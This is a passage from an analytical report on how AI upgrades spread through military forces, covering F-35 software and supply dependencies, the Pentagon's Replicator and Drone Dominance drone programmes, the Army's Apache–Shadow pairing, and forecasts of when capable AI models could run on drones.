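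| What the United States could withhold | Likely effect on jets already delivered |
|---|---|
| Software releases | They keep their existing functions and faults |
| Mission data | They become worse at recognising new or altered threats |
| TR-3 conversion kits | Older jets can't run the newest software |
| Spare parts and repairs | Fewer jets can fly |

Mission data files are libraries that help the aircraft recognise what its sensors detect, such as the radar of a particular air defence missile. Specialists must revise them as opponents change their equipment. Much of this work takes place at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where Britain, Australia and Canada share one laboratory and Norway and Italy share another. This arrangement gives these countries some influence over their own data, but their laboratories are on an American base.

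The United States decided in 2009 not to give its F-35 partners the aircraft's source code, so they can't fix a serious software fault themselves or freely add their own functions. They also know less than one might expect about the programme they help pay for. According to Allison (2026), in *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report*, a British minister said in September 2026 that his department had not seen GAO's withheld report.

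Spare parts are probably the most powerful means of control. F-35 users draw on a shared global pool, and even the United States can't get enough from it. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that the US fleet was mission capable 44 percent of the time in fiscal 2025, down from 67 percent in 2021. It lists a lack of spares and heavy reliance on contractors among the long-standing problems. Masiello said the support system was built for 700 to 800 jets. A customer cut off from the pool would start with few spares of its own.

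Lockheed has some of this power over the US government too. Masiello told senators that his office was only now getting the access it needed to repair parts itself and to see how much repair capacity existed. In October 2026 the Pentagon and Lockheed agreed on a framework for at least 850 more American jets, along with ten years of modification kits and support. *Pentagon, Lockheed agree to 10-year deal for 850 F-35 jets* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the framework also covers foreign orders and still needs approval and money from Congress. If it goes ahead, Lockheed will supply both the upgrades and much of the upkeep well into the 2030s.

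The hardware requirement makes this upgrade easier to control than a software-only upgrade. Someone who obtained the Block 4 code would still need an F-35, TR-3 computers and a depot that could install them in it.

### The "kill switch" claims

In March 2025 the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine, and some Europeans began to ask whether it could also switch off the F-35s it had sold them. Joachim Schranzhofer, a spokesman for the German sensor maker Hensoldt, told the newspaper Bild that such a kill switch was more than a rumour, but that it would be easier to ground the jets through their mission-planning system.

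The F-35 Joint Program Office, which runs the programme for the Pentagon, replied that there was no kill switch. Belgium's chief of defence, Frederik Vansina, said he had no indication that one existed and that the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft. Switzerland's defence ministry also denied that anyone could block its jets from outside.

These officials had reasons to reassure the public, since they were selling the aircraft or defending a decision to buy it, and customers without the source code can't easily prove that a hidden function is absent. But a remote switch is unlikely, because nobody has produced evidence of one and building it would be risky. An enemy who discovered it might be able to use it against American F-35s, and its discovery by a customer would badly damage American arms exports.

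Schranzhofer's second point is stronger, and the denials don't address it. The United States doesn't need a switch if it can withhold data, software and parts. A jet with old mission data can still take off the next morning, although its pilot may face more danger. A shortage of parts would ground a growing share of the fleet over weeks or months, which could be too slow to stop a short war, especially if the customer has a good stock of spares.

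The United States has the most control over exported F-35s before it delivers them. It removed Turkey from the programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air defence system, and Turkey never received the jets it had ordered. The United States has not yet cut off all support to another country's working F-35 fleet, so nobody knows how long such a fleet could keep flying.

### Israel's separate arrangements

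Israel negotiated more independence than any other customer. Its version, the F-35I Adir, carries Israeli electronic warfare equipment and an Israeli command and communications system. Israel can add its own weapons, does heavy maintenance at home and has a dedicated test aircraft for trying its changes, so it can make some upgrades without waiting for an American release.

Israel got these terms because it was an early and unusually close customer with its own advanced arms industry. Other buyers would struggle to use the same freedom even if the United States offered it, because they would also need engineers, test ranges and intelligence on enemy radars.

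Israel still depends on the United States for new aircraft, engines and most spare parts. Other governments have found it hard to use the parts supply to put pressure on Israel. In February 2024, a Dutch appeals court ordered the Netherlands to stop exporting F-35 parts to Israel, but Israel continued to fly the jets in combat. When Britain suspended about 30 arms export licences for Israel that September, it exempted F-35 components that went into the global pool, saying it couldn't stop them reaching Israel without disrupting the whole programme. The pool gives the United States, which leads the programme, much more power than it gives a country that supplies only some of the parts.

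## Replicator and the attempt to field new drones

The F-35's modernisation shows how slowly an upgrade can reach an aircraft already in service. In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, an initiative to buy new drones in bulk rather than upgrade existing systems. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, promised to field thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. They would operate in several domains, including the air and the sea, and be "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose in combat.

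By August 2025 the armed forces had received only hundreds of Replicator drones. New hardware can spread faster than that. In 2026 companies delivered more than 13,000 other new drones to the Pentagon in under six months, and Ukraine and Russia build millions a year.

### Hundreds instead of thousands

The fullest account is *Move Fast and Scale*, by Hicks herself and her former speechwriter, Aaron Sherman. They write that Replicator was to cost about $1 billion over two years, without a new budget line. The military services ran the purchases, and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, coordinated them. To save time, officials checked requirements, contracts and factory capacity in parallel. Officials chose the first systems in December 2023, and deliveries began in May 2024, as Rosenberg reports in *First Replicator unmanned systems delivered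 to US armed forces*.

Replicator made its first delivery nine months after it was announced, which is very fast for the Pentagon. The Pentagon's costliest weapons programmes take more than 12 years on average to deliver usable equipment, according to a government audit cited by Averre in *The Future of Warfare Belongs to Old Drones With New Tricks*. But Replicator's planners had looked for systems that were ready or nearly ready. Steckler reports that most of the drones delivered by the deadline were Switchblades, a loitering munition that AeroVironment already made and that had struggled in Ukraine. Although the Pentagon was mostly buying more of an existing weapon, it still fell short of its goal.

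The Switchblade's price doesn't fully explain the shortfall. At roughly $100,000 each, $1 billion would have bought 10,000 of them. The money also had to pay for other systems and software, but even half of it would have bought several thousand Switchblades.

Officials disagree about whether Replicator failed. The Pentagon keeps the exact number of drones secret. T.S. Allen, who directed the project at DIU until mid-2025, said his team had delivered hundreds of drones and put thousands more on contract, which he counted as "sort of, mission accomplished" (Aviation Today (2025)). But Hicks had promised drones in the field, and drones on contract don't meet that promise. Hicks and Sherman say the initiative was on track when they left office in January 2025. They don't know whether it met the deadline but suggest it may have reached its goal since.

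Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that purchasing rules caused many of its problems. Because the money came from the services' existing budgets, the services insisted on using their existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft, and some of the officers involved may have lacked the technical expertise. One office then managed the Switchblade's aircraft and another managed its munition. Hicks and Sherman placed more blame on Congress, which passed the 2024 defence budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025. Both explanations are plausible, and the decision not to give Replicator a separate budget exposed it to both problems.

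Responsible Statecraft, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that some of the drones were unreliable, others cost too much or took too long to build, and a few existed only as concepts when officials selected them. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could command large numbers of different drones. Replicator is therefore not a clean contrast with the upgrades, because software problems helped to hold back a programme for buying hardware.

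Supporters told The Washington Times (2025) that Replicator's more important achievement was changing how the Pentagon buys weapons. They may be right, but the war in Ukraine was pushing officials towards the same reforms, so it is hard to say how much Replicator added.

### American drone purchases since Replicator

The Pentagon told The Washington Times that it had moved the whole Replicator portfolio to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group within Special Operations Command. A separate task force took over Replicator's second phase, on defences against drones.

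The Pentagon now makes its largest purchases of small attack drones through another effort, the Drone Dominance Program. Military operators fly competing drones in contests called Gauntlets, and the Pentagon buys from the companies with the best scores. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reports that the first contest led to orders for about 30,000 drones. The Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 after the second, in September 2026, and wants more than 200,000 by 2027.

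Deliveries have been late. *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reports that on 25 August, more than five months after the first contest, the programme's public tracker showed 13,440 drones delivered out of 22,320 ordered. The schedule had allowed four and a half months for the full order. Only three of the 11 companies had finished, and some of the delivered drones were still awaiting inspection. Roblin thinks the likely cause is a shortage of non-Chinese motors, batteries, chips and other parts, since American law bars the armed forces from using Chinese ones.

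Even so, the Pentagon received many times more drones in those months than Replicator had delivered in two years. The new drones are much simpler and cheaper. Steckler puts the contracts at stake at about $1 billion. If that is the cost of the whole programme, 200,000 drones would cost about $5,000 each, a twentieth of the price of a Switchblade.

The Pentagon could also buy designs that had already been used in war. The top scorer in the first contest was a fibre-optic Shrike from the Ukrainian company Skyfall and its British partner, Skycutter. Another winner, the American arm of F-Drones, had delivered all 2,000 of its drones by August. F-Drones makes Ukraine's LITAVR interceptor.

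These numbers measure the spread of drones more than the spread of AI. Steckler says every unmanned system still needs at least one human pilot, and he expects the US military to end up with many cheap, human-controlled drones and far fewer large autonomous ones. Replicator promised autonomy, so even a large fleet of piloted FPV drones would not fulfil that promise.

Other headline figures also need careful reading. In November 2026 the Pentagon said it had sent more than 25,000 unmanned and counter-drone systems to Central Command that year, for about $782 million. More than 24,000 of these were defences against drones, and just over 1,300 were one-way attack drones, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026).

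The fastest American example of new hardware is the LUCAS, a long-range attack drone that SpektreWorks, a small company, copied from Iran's Shahed. SpektreWorks won a $30 million contract in summer 2025. Central Command announced its first LUCAS squadron in the Middle East on 3 December (Seapower's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026)), and the drones were in combat within a year of the contract. Saab and Helsing took about as long to get their AI agent from a test scenario to a first flight on an existing jet. Copying a proven design saved SpektreWorks a lot of work, and nobody outside the company knows how many drones it can build. Still, LUCAS is a clear counterexample to the claim that upgrades are always faster than new hardware.

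The Pentagon also wants a new command to spread drones and robots through all the services. Defence Secretary Hegseth announced the plan for this Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026. It would open by October 2027 and needs approval from Congress, according to *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’* (Weeks, 2026).

### Which barriers an upgrade avoids

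Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups, using autonomous drones as his main example. Six of the groups are directly relevant to the choice between new hardware and upgrades. The last column of the table is an inference from his examples and the earlier cases.

| Barrier | Effect on new drones | Can an upgrade avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical limits | Small drones can't carry enough power and computing for the best models | No, and older computers may make it worse |
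| Culture | Officers protect the aircraft on which they built their careers | Partly, if the upgrade leaves their jobs alone |
| Purchasing rules | Approval is slow and several offices share responsibility | Partly, if an existing contract covers it |
| Industry | Parts are scarce and labour is expensive | Mostly, if it needs no new hardware |
| Testing | Complex aircraft can take years to clear | Partly, because software is cheaper to test |
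| Integration | Units need training, spare parts and new ways to share airspace | Partly, because crews and bases already exist |

The clearest advantage is in manufacturing. A Ukrainian drone maker told Steckler that it pays its average worker $500 a month, while a comparable American worker earns more than $5,000. Another manufacturer said that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive" because of the ban on Chinese parts. That must be an exaggeration or refer to particular parts, because Roblin reports that American companies can now build FPV drones at close to Ukrainian and Russian prices. Software that runs on existing computers avoids most of these costs, but a homing module with its own processor and camera does not.

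Politics also tends to favour equipment already in service. The Air Force has tried for more than a decade to retire the Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone, and spend the money on a drone better suited to electronic warfare, but Congress has repeatedly stopped it. Keeping old aircraft in service also keeps them available for upgrades, though some may not be worth upgrading.

Slow testing can cancel out the time saved by a fast start on either route. The Navy ordered the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, in 2012 and flew it a year later. The Pentagon didn't clear it for operations until 2019, and in 2024 the Navy decided to give it up. Too little testing can be just as harmful. Steckler says the Switchblade wasn't ready for the jamming in Ukraine because its initial testing was limited.

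Steckler concludes that software-only tools are simpler to build and scale than autonomous drones but still run into technical limits, institutional inertia and integration problems. Maven fits the first point. To illustrate the second, Steckler describes a Navy captain whose ship was fighting the Houthis in Yemen in 2024. The captain put off installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. The update was ready, but the crew had not received the doctrine or training to trust it. The story comes from one anonymous official, and the captain may have been right to wait, but it shows how a single commander can hold up an update that costs almost nothing to copy.

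Poor data causes trouble too, and an armed force can buy a model much faster than it can organise the records the model needs. The manager of an Army AI project said in 2024 that the service's data was scattered and unlabelled, and a Navy official said the fleet keeps only a tiny part of what its warships record.

### The Apache and the Shadow

The US Army spent a decade trying to get more out of two aircraft it already owned, the Apache attack helicopter and the Shadow, a medium-sized reconnaissance drone. Steckler's squadron took part, so he knows the project well, but he is also one of its critics.

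The idea had worked before in Iraq, where a unit called Task Force ODIN paired drones with Apache helicopters in 2006. The colonel who commanded the brigade says the pairing raised mission success from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. ODIN chose its aircraft to suit each mission and kept changing its equipment and software as it learned.

In 2014 the Army began putting Apache helicopters and Shadow drones under one command. The Shadows would replace an old scout helicopter that the Army was retiring, and would find and mark targets for the Apaches to attack from behind cover. The choice looked sensible because soldiers knew the Shadow well and its manufacturer had designed it so that an Apache pilot could take control of it.

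The Shadow and the Apache were a poor match. The Shadow took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in wind and rain that an Apache could handle, so it often couldn't keep up. Its controls weren't well integrated into the helicopter's cockpit, and the crews were already busy. A pilot who stopped to fix a faulty link had to look away from the helicopter's own sensors. The transfer also took the Shadow from the infantry brigades that had used it for reconnaissance. A former operator told Steckler that the infantry considered it "a valued asset" and the aviation units "just a liability".

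Some units began leaving their Shadows at home when they went to war. The Army continued the programme anyway until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for the unit's commitment to the pairing. It was still publishing papers praising the idea in 2024, months after announcing that it would end the programme. Steckler blames a culture that rewards officers for persisting and reporting success, and gives junior leaders few ways to say that something doesn't work.

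The pairing was clearly an upgrade, although it relied more on a data link and shared controls than on AI. It had the advantages that upgrades should have, including aircraft in service, trained crews and an interface that the manufacturer had already built. Yet the Army gained little from it, while SpektreWorks got a new drone into combat in less than a year. ODIN, the success in Iraq, had also used existing equipment. The two projects had different results because of how well the aircraft suited the job and whether commanders changed course when they found a problem, much more than because of the age of the platforms.

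Upgrading an old platform may also involve a lot of organisational change, which a contrast between old and new platforms leaves out. Moving the Shadow between branches of the Army was a large change, but the Army still treated the drone as an accessory to the helicopter. Replicator had a similar weakness. Steckler says it came with no new doctrine or organisation, so units received new drones without guidance on how to fight with them.

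### What a major war changes

Ukraine's annual drone output grew about 900-fold between 2022 and 2025, and almost all of it was new hardware. Since new weapons could be scaled up this quickly during the war, the fast adoption of an upgrade in the same war may have little to do with its being an upgrade.

War makes armies more willing to accept failure. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that his side does not worry about sending faulty equipment to the front: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That attitude makes much more sense for a $400 drone than for a piloted fighter jet.

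War also changes the rules for fielding weapons. Ukraine used to take one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system, and can now do it in as little as two weeks. Ukraine and Russia also let their manufacturers use Chinese parts. The United States could in principle do the same without a war, but using Chinese parts would make it depend on its main rival for its weapons.

Ruzic describes how Ukrainian charities such as Come Back Alive provide extra money quickly, collecting donations and meeting particular needs at the front within days. The US military had about $1 trillion in 2026, so its problem with small drones is hardly a lack of funds. Replicator's officials spent months getting permission to move a small fraction of that sum between accounts.

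The front also provides constant feedback, as it did to the makers of Ukraine's homing modules. Ruzic thinks countries at peace can copy some of Ukraine's methods, such as placing engineers with units, but can't reproduce the public support and tolerance of risk that come from a threat to national survival. Drone Dominance partly tests that view, since it has used competition and quick orders to get new drones without such a threat, though it has been late.

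War doesn't always speed up procurement. During the Iraq war, when the survival of the United States was not at stake, the Pentagon eventually bought tens of thousands of armoured vehicles designed to withstand roadside bombs. Hicks and Sherman describe this as a wartime success and say that casualties were about 75 percent lower than in the older Humvees. But Robert Gates, the defence secretary, recalled that no senior official supported his plan to buy the vehicles quickly, and Steckler says that hundreds of people had already died because of years of delay.

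Ukraine needed F-16s badly and the aircraft already existed, but it had to wait while its pilots learned to fly them. The United States agreed to the transfer in May 2023, and the first jets arrived in August 2024. They had little effect for several more months, during which some crashed.

Upgrades do not clearly spread faster than new weapons when the two are compared within the same war, which is a fairer test. Homing modules spread slowly in Ukraine while drone production rose sharply, and Russia reportedly launched the new V2U more often than the upgraded Lancet. Wartime pressure therefore explains much of the speed in both countries. Low cost also helps explain it, because the weapons that spread fastest were cheap enough to replace after a failure.

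War seems to have advanced drones more than autonomy. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and was still recruiting, which it would have little need to do if software could replace them. Steckler expects that in a major war the US military would also turn to large numbers of cheap, simple drones instead of waiting for reliable autonomous ones.

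## What the cases show about the theories

Several AI upgrades in the seven cases reached a first test or first order within months, but few are known to have reached most of a fleet. Their speed depended more on how hard the task was and whether the equipment could already run the software than on how old the equipment was. No upgrade has yet clearly changed how a force fights.

Replicator is the only one of the seven that was mainly a purchase of new hardware, so it serves as a comparison.

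| Case | Time to first use | Share of the fleet | Other forces | Reorganisation | Where somebody could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homing modules, Ukraine | Nearly two years to develop a leading module; weeks to fit a mature one to another drone | Orders equal to 0.5% of drones built in 2024; now unknown | Russia developed its own | Up to a day's training | Supply of processors and cameras; untested |
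| Machine vision, Russia | Unknown for homing; about a year from first reports of the V2U to tests of its system on the Molniya | Homing on all Molniyas now built; autonomous share unknown | Ukraine developed its own | An extra tool in existing courses | Sanctions on American chips; resellers got round them |
| AI pilots, Gripen E and F-16 | Not in service; under 6 months and 27 months to a first flight | None | None | Unknown | Export licences, safety approval, retraining; untested |
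| Language model in Maven | Integrated within about two months of the announcement; in combat by early 2026 | Over 100,000 Maven users; how many use the model is unknown | Allies buy Maven; their access to the model is unknown | None known | Anthropic refused new terms; Palantir replaced its model in about four months |
| Open-weight models, China | One to two months from release to first known tender; use in operations unconfirmed | Unknown | Russian developers adapt the same models | Unknown | Nowhere once the weights are public; chips until delivery |
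| F-35 Block 4 | Some functions in service; full package at least 13 years | A fifth of US jets had the new computers in September 2025, none ready for combat | 19 countries, through the US programme | Unknown | Software, data, kits and parts; untested on a working fleet |
| Replicator | Nine months to first delivery | Hundreds of drones, not the thousands promised; exact number secret | None known | No new doctrine or units | Congress and the services' budgets |

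The share of the fleet that has the capability is at least partly unknown in five of the seven rows. This is a serious gap because a capability that a few units have tried is very different from one that most units have.

### First use and wide use

Adoption-capacity theory predicts that upgrades will spread faster than new hardware built for the same purpose. The early stages of the cases seem to support this, but only weakly, because nobody was building a new machine for the same job at the same time. Palantir changed Maven's language model in about four months, Saab and Helsing had an AI agent flying a Gripen E in under six months, and a Chinese military tender mentioned DeepSeek within weeks of the company's best-known release.

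Closer comparisons often favor new hardware over upgrades. Russia reportedly launched the new V2U more often than the upgraded Lancet, the LUCAS drone went from contract to combat in less than a year, and the F-35's Block 4 upgrade will take almost as long as the original aircraft did. Replicator delivered drones slowly, but this is weak evidence that new designs take long, because most of those drones were Switchblades that were already in production.

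The prediction therefore does not hold in general, but adding software is quick when the platform already has a suitable computer and its designers left a way to add new programs.

Ukraine's 0.5 percent share in 2024 shows why first use is a poor measure of how fast AI capability spreads. Putting a module on each of the 9 million drones planned for 2026 would take 900 times as many modules as Ukraine began buying in 2024. In August 2026, Steckler wrote that FPV drones flown entirely by pilots still "vastly outnumber" semi-autonomous ones in Ukraine.

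Much of the difference between the cases comes from how often somebody has to install something. Only Maven gets the full benefit of code that costs nothing to copy, because its language model runs on shared servers and one change can reach tens of thousands of users. An older F-35 has to go into a depot once, and an FPV drone needs a new module for every attack.

The Molniya is the main exception, since its builders now put homing on every drone they make. They used a very simple tracker and added it early in the design's life, and that early timing also makes the Molniya a borderline case of an upgrade.

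### Spread within a force and between states

The Gillis' argument implies that an upgrade will stay within the installed base. This holds fairly well for complicated systems within a single force. Block 4 code is useless without an F-35 and its new computers, and a language model can't speed up targeting for a force whose sensor data is still scattered across separate systems.

The theory fails for small drones. Russian developers moved the V2U's arrangement of camera and computer to the Molniya, and they use the Susanin navigation module, or systems based on it, in three quite different aircraft. If the American and German plans to move AI pilots from fighters into uncrewed jets succeed, those transfers will be exceptions too.

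The seven cases contain less evidence on spread between states, and none contains good evidence that one armed force copied another's upgrade. F-35 partners and Maven's foreign customers bought the capability from its supplier. Chinese and Russian developers downloaded foreign language models. Russia and Ukraine seem to have developed homing separately because each faced the other's jamming.

The clearest case of copying is a whole weapon, the LUCAS, which SpektreWorks reverse-engineered from Iran's Shahed. It is some evidence against the Gillis' view that copying has become very hard. But their main evidence came from stealth fighters and jet engines, which are much more complex than the Shahed, so the LUCAS narrows their claim but doesn't refute it.

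Forecasts of which states will acquire or sell a weapon deserve caution. In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare – A Ten Year Review*, Michael Kreuzer checked the findings of his 2014 dissertation on the spread of drones against ten years of drone warfare. He had been largely right that few states would get revolutionary strategic drones and that tactical drones would spread widely, but wrong about which new countries would become major exporters and how counter-drone technology would spread.

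### Did any upgrade change how a force fights?

People who use the upgrades still do recognisably the same jobs. Ukrainian pilots fly to the target area and choose the target, and Maven's users still check targets and send them to a commander for approval. The most direct evidence is Steckler's judgement that faster targeting has not changed how the United States fights.

This is what Ding and Dafoe would expect, but it supports their theory only weakly, because the theory allows decades for the full effect. Their example is the transistor. Within ten years of its introduction, manufacturers were putting semiconductors into hearing aids and computers, but the telephone industry took much longer, although its needs had largely inspired the research. Somebody who judged the transistor after ten years would have seen some useful products and missed most of its importance. The seven cases don't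 show whether AI upgrades are at a similar stage or will never amount to much more than they do now.

Warfare in Ukraine has changed a great deal, mostly because of the drones themselves. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that several trends there together amount to a revolution in military affairs, a structural shift in which new technology leads to new ways of fighting and lasting changes in military organisations. Two of these trends, the large numbers of cheap precise weapons and the growing difficulty of manoeuvre, owe much more to piloted drones than to AI. Upgrades more plausibly contributed to another, the central role of networks, because software such as Delta connects equipment that armies already own.

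The biggest reorganisations also followed the drones. Ukraine and Russia each created a separate branch for unmanned systems, and the United States is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, for which the Pentagon has set deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). No case includes a new branch or command created for a homing module or a language model.

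The autonomous Molniya is the most likely future exception. If it works reliably, Russian units will need fewer drone pilots and more people who can plan missions.

### Control points

The prediction that upgrades leave fewer control points was too broad. It holds for open-weight models, which nobody can recall, but not for the F-35, because the United States can withhold much of what the jet needs after delivery.

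The most informative cases are those where someone tried to use a control point. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and Maven had another language model within about four months. The United States restricted sales to Russia, but Nvidia's computers still reached Russian drone makers through resellers. In both cases, the supply of substitutes or resold goods mattered more than whether the capability was an upgrade.

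Restrictions can slow new hardware too. The American ban on Chinese parts probably delayed the first Drone Dominance orders, although the buyer set that rule for itself and has good reason to follow it.

### How well each theory did

Horowitz's two variables, money and organisational change, predicted the easy part of adoption well. Ukraine's homing modules and the Molniya's tracker are cheap and quick to learn, and the forces wanted them as soon as they were available.

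But adoption-capacity theory did not predict that reels of optical cable would spread much faster than the modules, because it barely addresses competing solutions to the same problem. The Gillis' 2016 essay in The Diplomat is more useful here. They argued that even terrorists who needed nothing sophisticated had little reason to use drones, since mortars and car bombs were more cost-effective. Similarly, a Ukrainian brigade that can get cable has less reason to buy a module.

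The theory also leaves out demand from the front. The defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska told Steckler that some of Ukraine's most senior leaders at first resisted FPV and fibre-optic drones because they seemed low-tech. Pressure from the front overcame that resistance. By Horowitz's measures, the resistance should have slowed adoption, and it did give Russia an early advantage, but not for long.

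*Book Review*, a critique of Horowitz's 2010 book in the Yale Review of International Studies, raises two further problems that matter for upgrades. Horowitz asks whether a state has adopted an innovation but not how much of it the state has, so an army with 10,000 modules and an army with 9 million would both count as adopters. The review also warns of circular reasoning, in which an analyst infers from a state's adoption of an innovation that it had the necessary organisational capital.

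The same mistake is easy to make in reverse with the Gripen's AI pilot. Saab says its agents are ready, but the Swedish air force hasn't adopted them. That delay is the main evidence that the agents demand a great deal of organisational change, but it could equally mean that they aren't good enough yet.

Complementary assets explain the failures better. The F-35 needed computers before it could use its new functions, the PLA had to buy servers to run free software, and the Apache crews got a drone that couldn't keep up with their helicopters. Trust is also a complementary asset. *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026) treats acquiring AI and building service members' trust in it as separate challenges. The Navy captain who delayed an AI update off Yemen had the software but didn't trust it.

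The Gillis' theory is weakest on cheap drones. *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* described rich states' struggles with loitering munitions. Less than a decade later, Russian volunteers working in garages had designed the Molniya drone. The theory still works well for fighters and targeting networks, where one faulty connection can delay everything else.

Russia is also a hard case for Ding and Dafoe's industrial dependency hypothesis. Its drone makers depend heavily on foreign chips, yet they have built homing and apparently independent target selection from imported computers and open-source programs. Ding and Dafoe could fairly reply that one application does not transform an army. But then testing their hypothesis requires evidence from a whole armed force over a long period, not from a single upgrade.

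### Rival explanations

War, platform design, commercial parts and easy tasks could each explain the speed of adoption, even if it made no difference whether AI arrived in an upgrade or a new weapon. Some pairs of cases share most of these factors and differ in one.

War made both Ukraine and Russia adopt technology faster, but it can't explain why some technologies spread faster than others within the same war. The same pilots used homing modules and optical cable against the same jamming, starting at about the same time, but the cable spread much faster. Fast adoption also doesn't require a war for national survival. The Pentagon, which had struggled with Replicator, gave SpektreWorks its contract for the LUCAS before the war with Iran.

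The Gripen E and the F-16 are the best pair of cases for judging how much platform design matters. Both received an AI agent in peacetime, and the Gripen E, which is newer and has separate mission software, needed far less work. Some of that gap is due to the programmes' different aims. Design seems to matter more than age, since the F-35 is a modern jet and its computers were still too weak for many of its planned functions.

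Ruzic argues that the United States' problem with military AI is institutional, not technological. Replicator's trouble with budgets and contracts fits his view, but the F-35's shortage of processing power and cooling doesn't. Better management might still have dealt with that shortage sooner.

The closest comparison for commercial parts is between small attack drones built with and without Chinese components. Five months after their first contest, American suppliers, who were banned from using Chinese parts, had delivered about 60 percent of an order smaller than two days of Ukrainian production in 2025. Ukraine also had lower wages and years of practice, so the ban can explain only part of the difference.

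The Molniya gives the cleanest test of whether easy tasks spread first, because it allows two tasks to be compared on the same airframe, in the same army and the same war. Homing on a marked target is standard equipment. Choosing a target independently was still in tests in May 2026, and the scale of its use remains unclear. The harder task also needs a more expensive computer, so even this comparison can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of cost. Ukrainian experience also fits the idea that easy tasks spread first, since software that can follow a marked vehicle often fails to notice an unmarked one.

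These pairs suggest that the difficulty of the task and the design of the platform explain more than the choice between upgrading and buying new does. War and commercial parts mainly made armies more willing to try things and to throw away what failed.

### How far seven cases can be trusted

The seven cases are too few for statistical analysis, and they are not a random sample. They include some of the best-documented military AI projects in the world and an F-35 programme that is mostly not about AI. Two come from opposite sides of the same war. Cases from navies, or from countries such as India and Turkey, might show quite different patterns.

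Much of the evidence on performance comes from companies with something to sell. Other evidence is secret, including the number of Replicator drones, the PLA's classified purchases and the latest audit of the F-35. Kateryna Bondar's studies for CSIS provide much of the evidence on both Ukraine and Russia, and Steckler provides much of it on the United States, so an error by either would affect several comparisons.

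Successes are also more likely than failures to become public. If half of all upgrades failed, and successes were three times as likely to be reported, 75 percent of reported upgrades would be successes. Outsiders know about the Apache and Shadow failure in such detail largely because one of the officers involved later wrote about it. An AI module that a brigade tried for a week and then stopped using would probably leave no public record.

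This bias probably makes upgrades look somewhat faster and more useful in the table than they are. It affects new weapons less, because a failed weapons programme has its own budget line and draws criticism from legislators, which makes it harder to hide than a failed software update.

### How long upgrades can keep up with better AI

The drone upgrades so far use small programs that do one or two things. The most capable AI models are far too large for a drone, so an upgrade can add them only if the models shrink or the drone's computer improves. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a November 2026 paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, forecasts when models as capable as today's best could run on board.

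The forecast compares the limits on what hardware drones can carry with the trend toward smaller models that perform as well as larger ones. If the hardware limits and the trend both hold, these smaller models will fit on most drones in one to three years at the earliest.

A simple formula shows how a forecast of this kind works. Suppose the memory needed for a given level of performance halves every T months. A model that now needs M gigabytes will fit into m gigabytes after

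T × log₂(M/m) months.

DeepSeek's R1 needs about 671 gigabytes of memory, and the largest Jetson Orin has 64, so the model would have to halve in size about 3.4 times to fit. If models halved in size every six months, that would take 20 months, and fitting R1 on a cheaper computer with 8 gigabytes would take 38. The six-month figure is only an assumption, and R1 is no longer among the best models, but the example shows why the smallest drones will probably be the last to run such models.

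The model must be fast and reliable as well as small enough to fit into memory. GovAI finds that today's general-purpose systems are still too slow for many drone tasks and have not been shown to work reliably in changing conditions. *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models as copilots* (2026) describes flight simulations in which two models, with 8 and 11 billion parameters, took so long to answer on limited hardware that the drone hovered, drifted and crashed. A compressed model with 1.8 billion parameters completed 80 percent of its baseline missions.

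Moving a model to a drone's computer is a very small-scale case of Gillis's integration problem, and it can also go wrong in ways that the model's size doesn't predict. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) reports tests of small models on a Mac and then on a board of the kind a drone could carry. The same model file ran 12 to 17 times slower on the board, and some of its answers were different. A model that took one second on the Mac would take at least 12 on the board, during which a drone flying at 80 km/h would cover about 270 metres. The researchers also tried to move four decision models to the board, and three never answered a question, each for a different reason.

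If better models do need new onboard computers, the effect will depend on the platform. FPV makers can put a new computer into the next batch, since the old drones will soon be gone. But a Jetson at a few hundred dollars could nearly double the cost of a $448 drone. An air force would face something closer to Block 4, with new electronics, depot visits and limited cooling.

Drones could instead use a large model on a distant server, but that brings back the radio link that jamming can cut. GovAI expects armed forces to combine these approaches. The most sophisticated autonomy would come first from remote computers and from small numbers of large, expensive machines, while cheap mass-produced drones would have narrower abilities. Steckler, who works at GovAI, thinks big new uncrewed aircraft such as Anduril's YFQ-44A will soon be able to carry the computing hardware they need. If so, new designs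 would get the best models before most systems already in service do.

By the time an ordinary drone can run a model as good as the best models of late 2026, data centres will have better ones. Software updates can still improve the drone repeatedly at low cost, but it will remain some way behind. Faster chips could shorten the lag, but somebody would have to buy and fit them and supply the power to run them.

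## Controls on software, chips and model weights

Once a foreign force owns a drone or fighter, a government can no longer refuse the export, but it can still try to restrict the software, chips and AI model weights that the force adds. Export rules work reasonably well for software that a company writes for a particular weapon. They have little effect on the free vision programs and cheap computers that Russia uses to upgrade its drones. Suppliers can sometimes do more than licensing offices, but only while the customer still needs something from them.

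### Military software and published code

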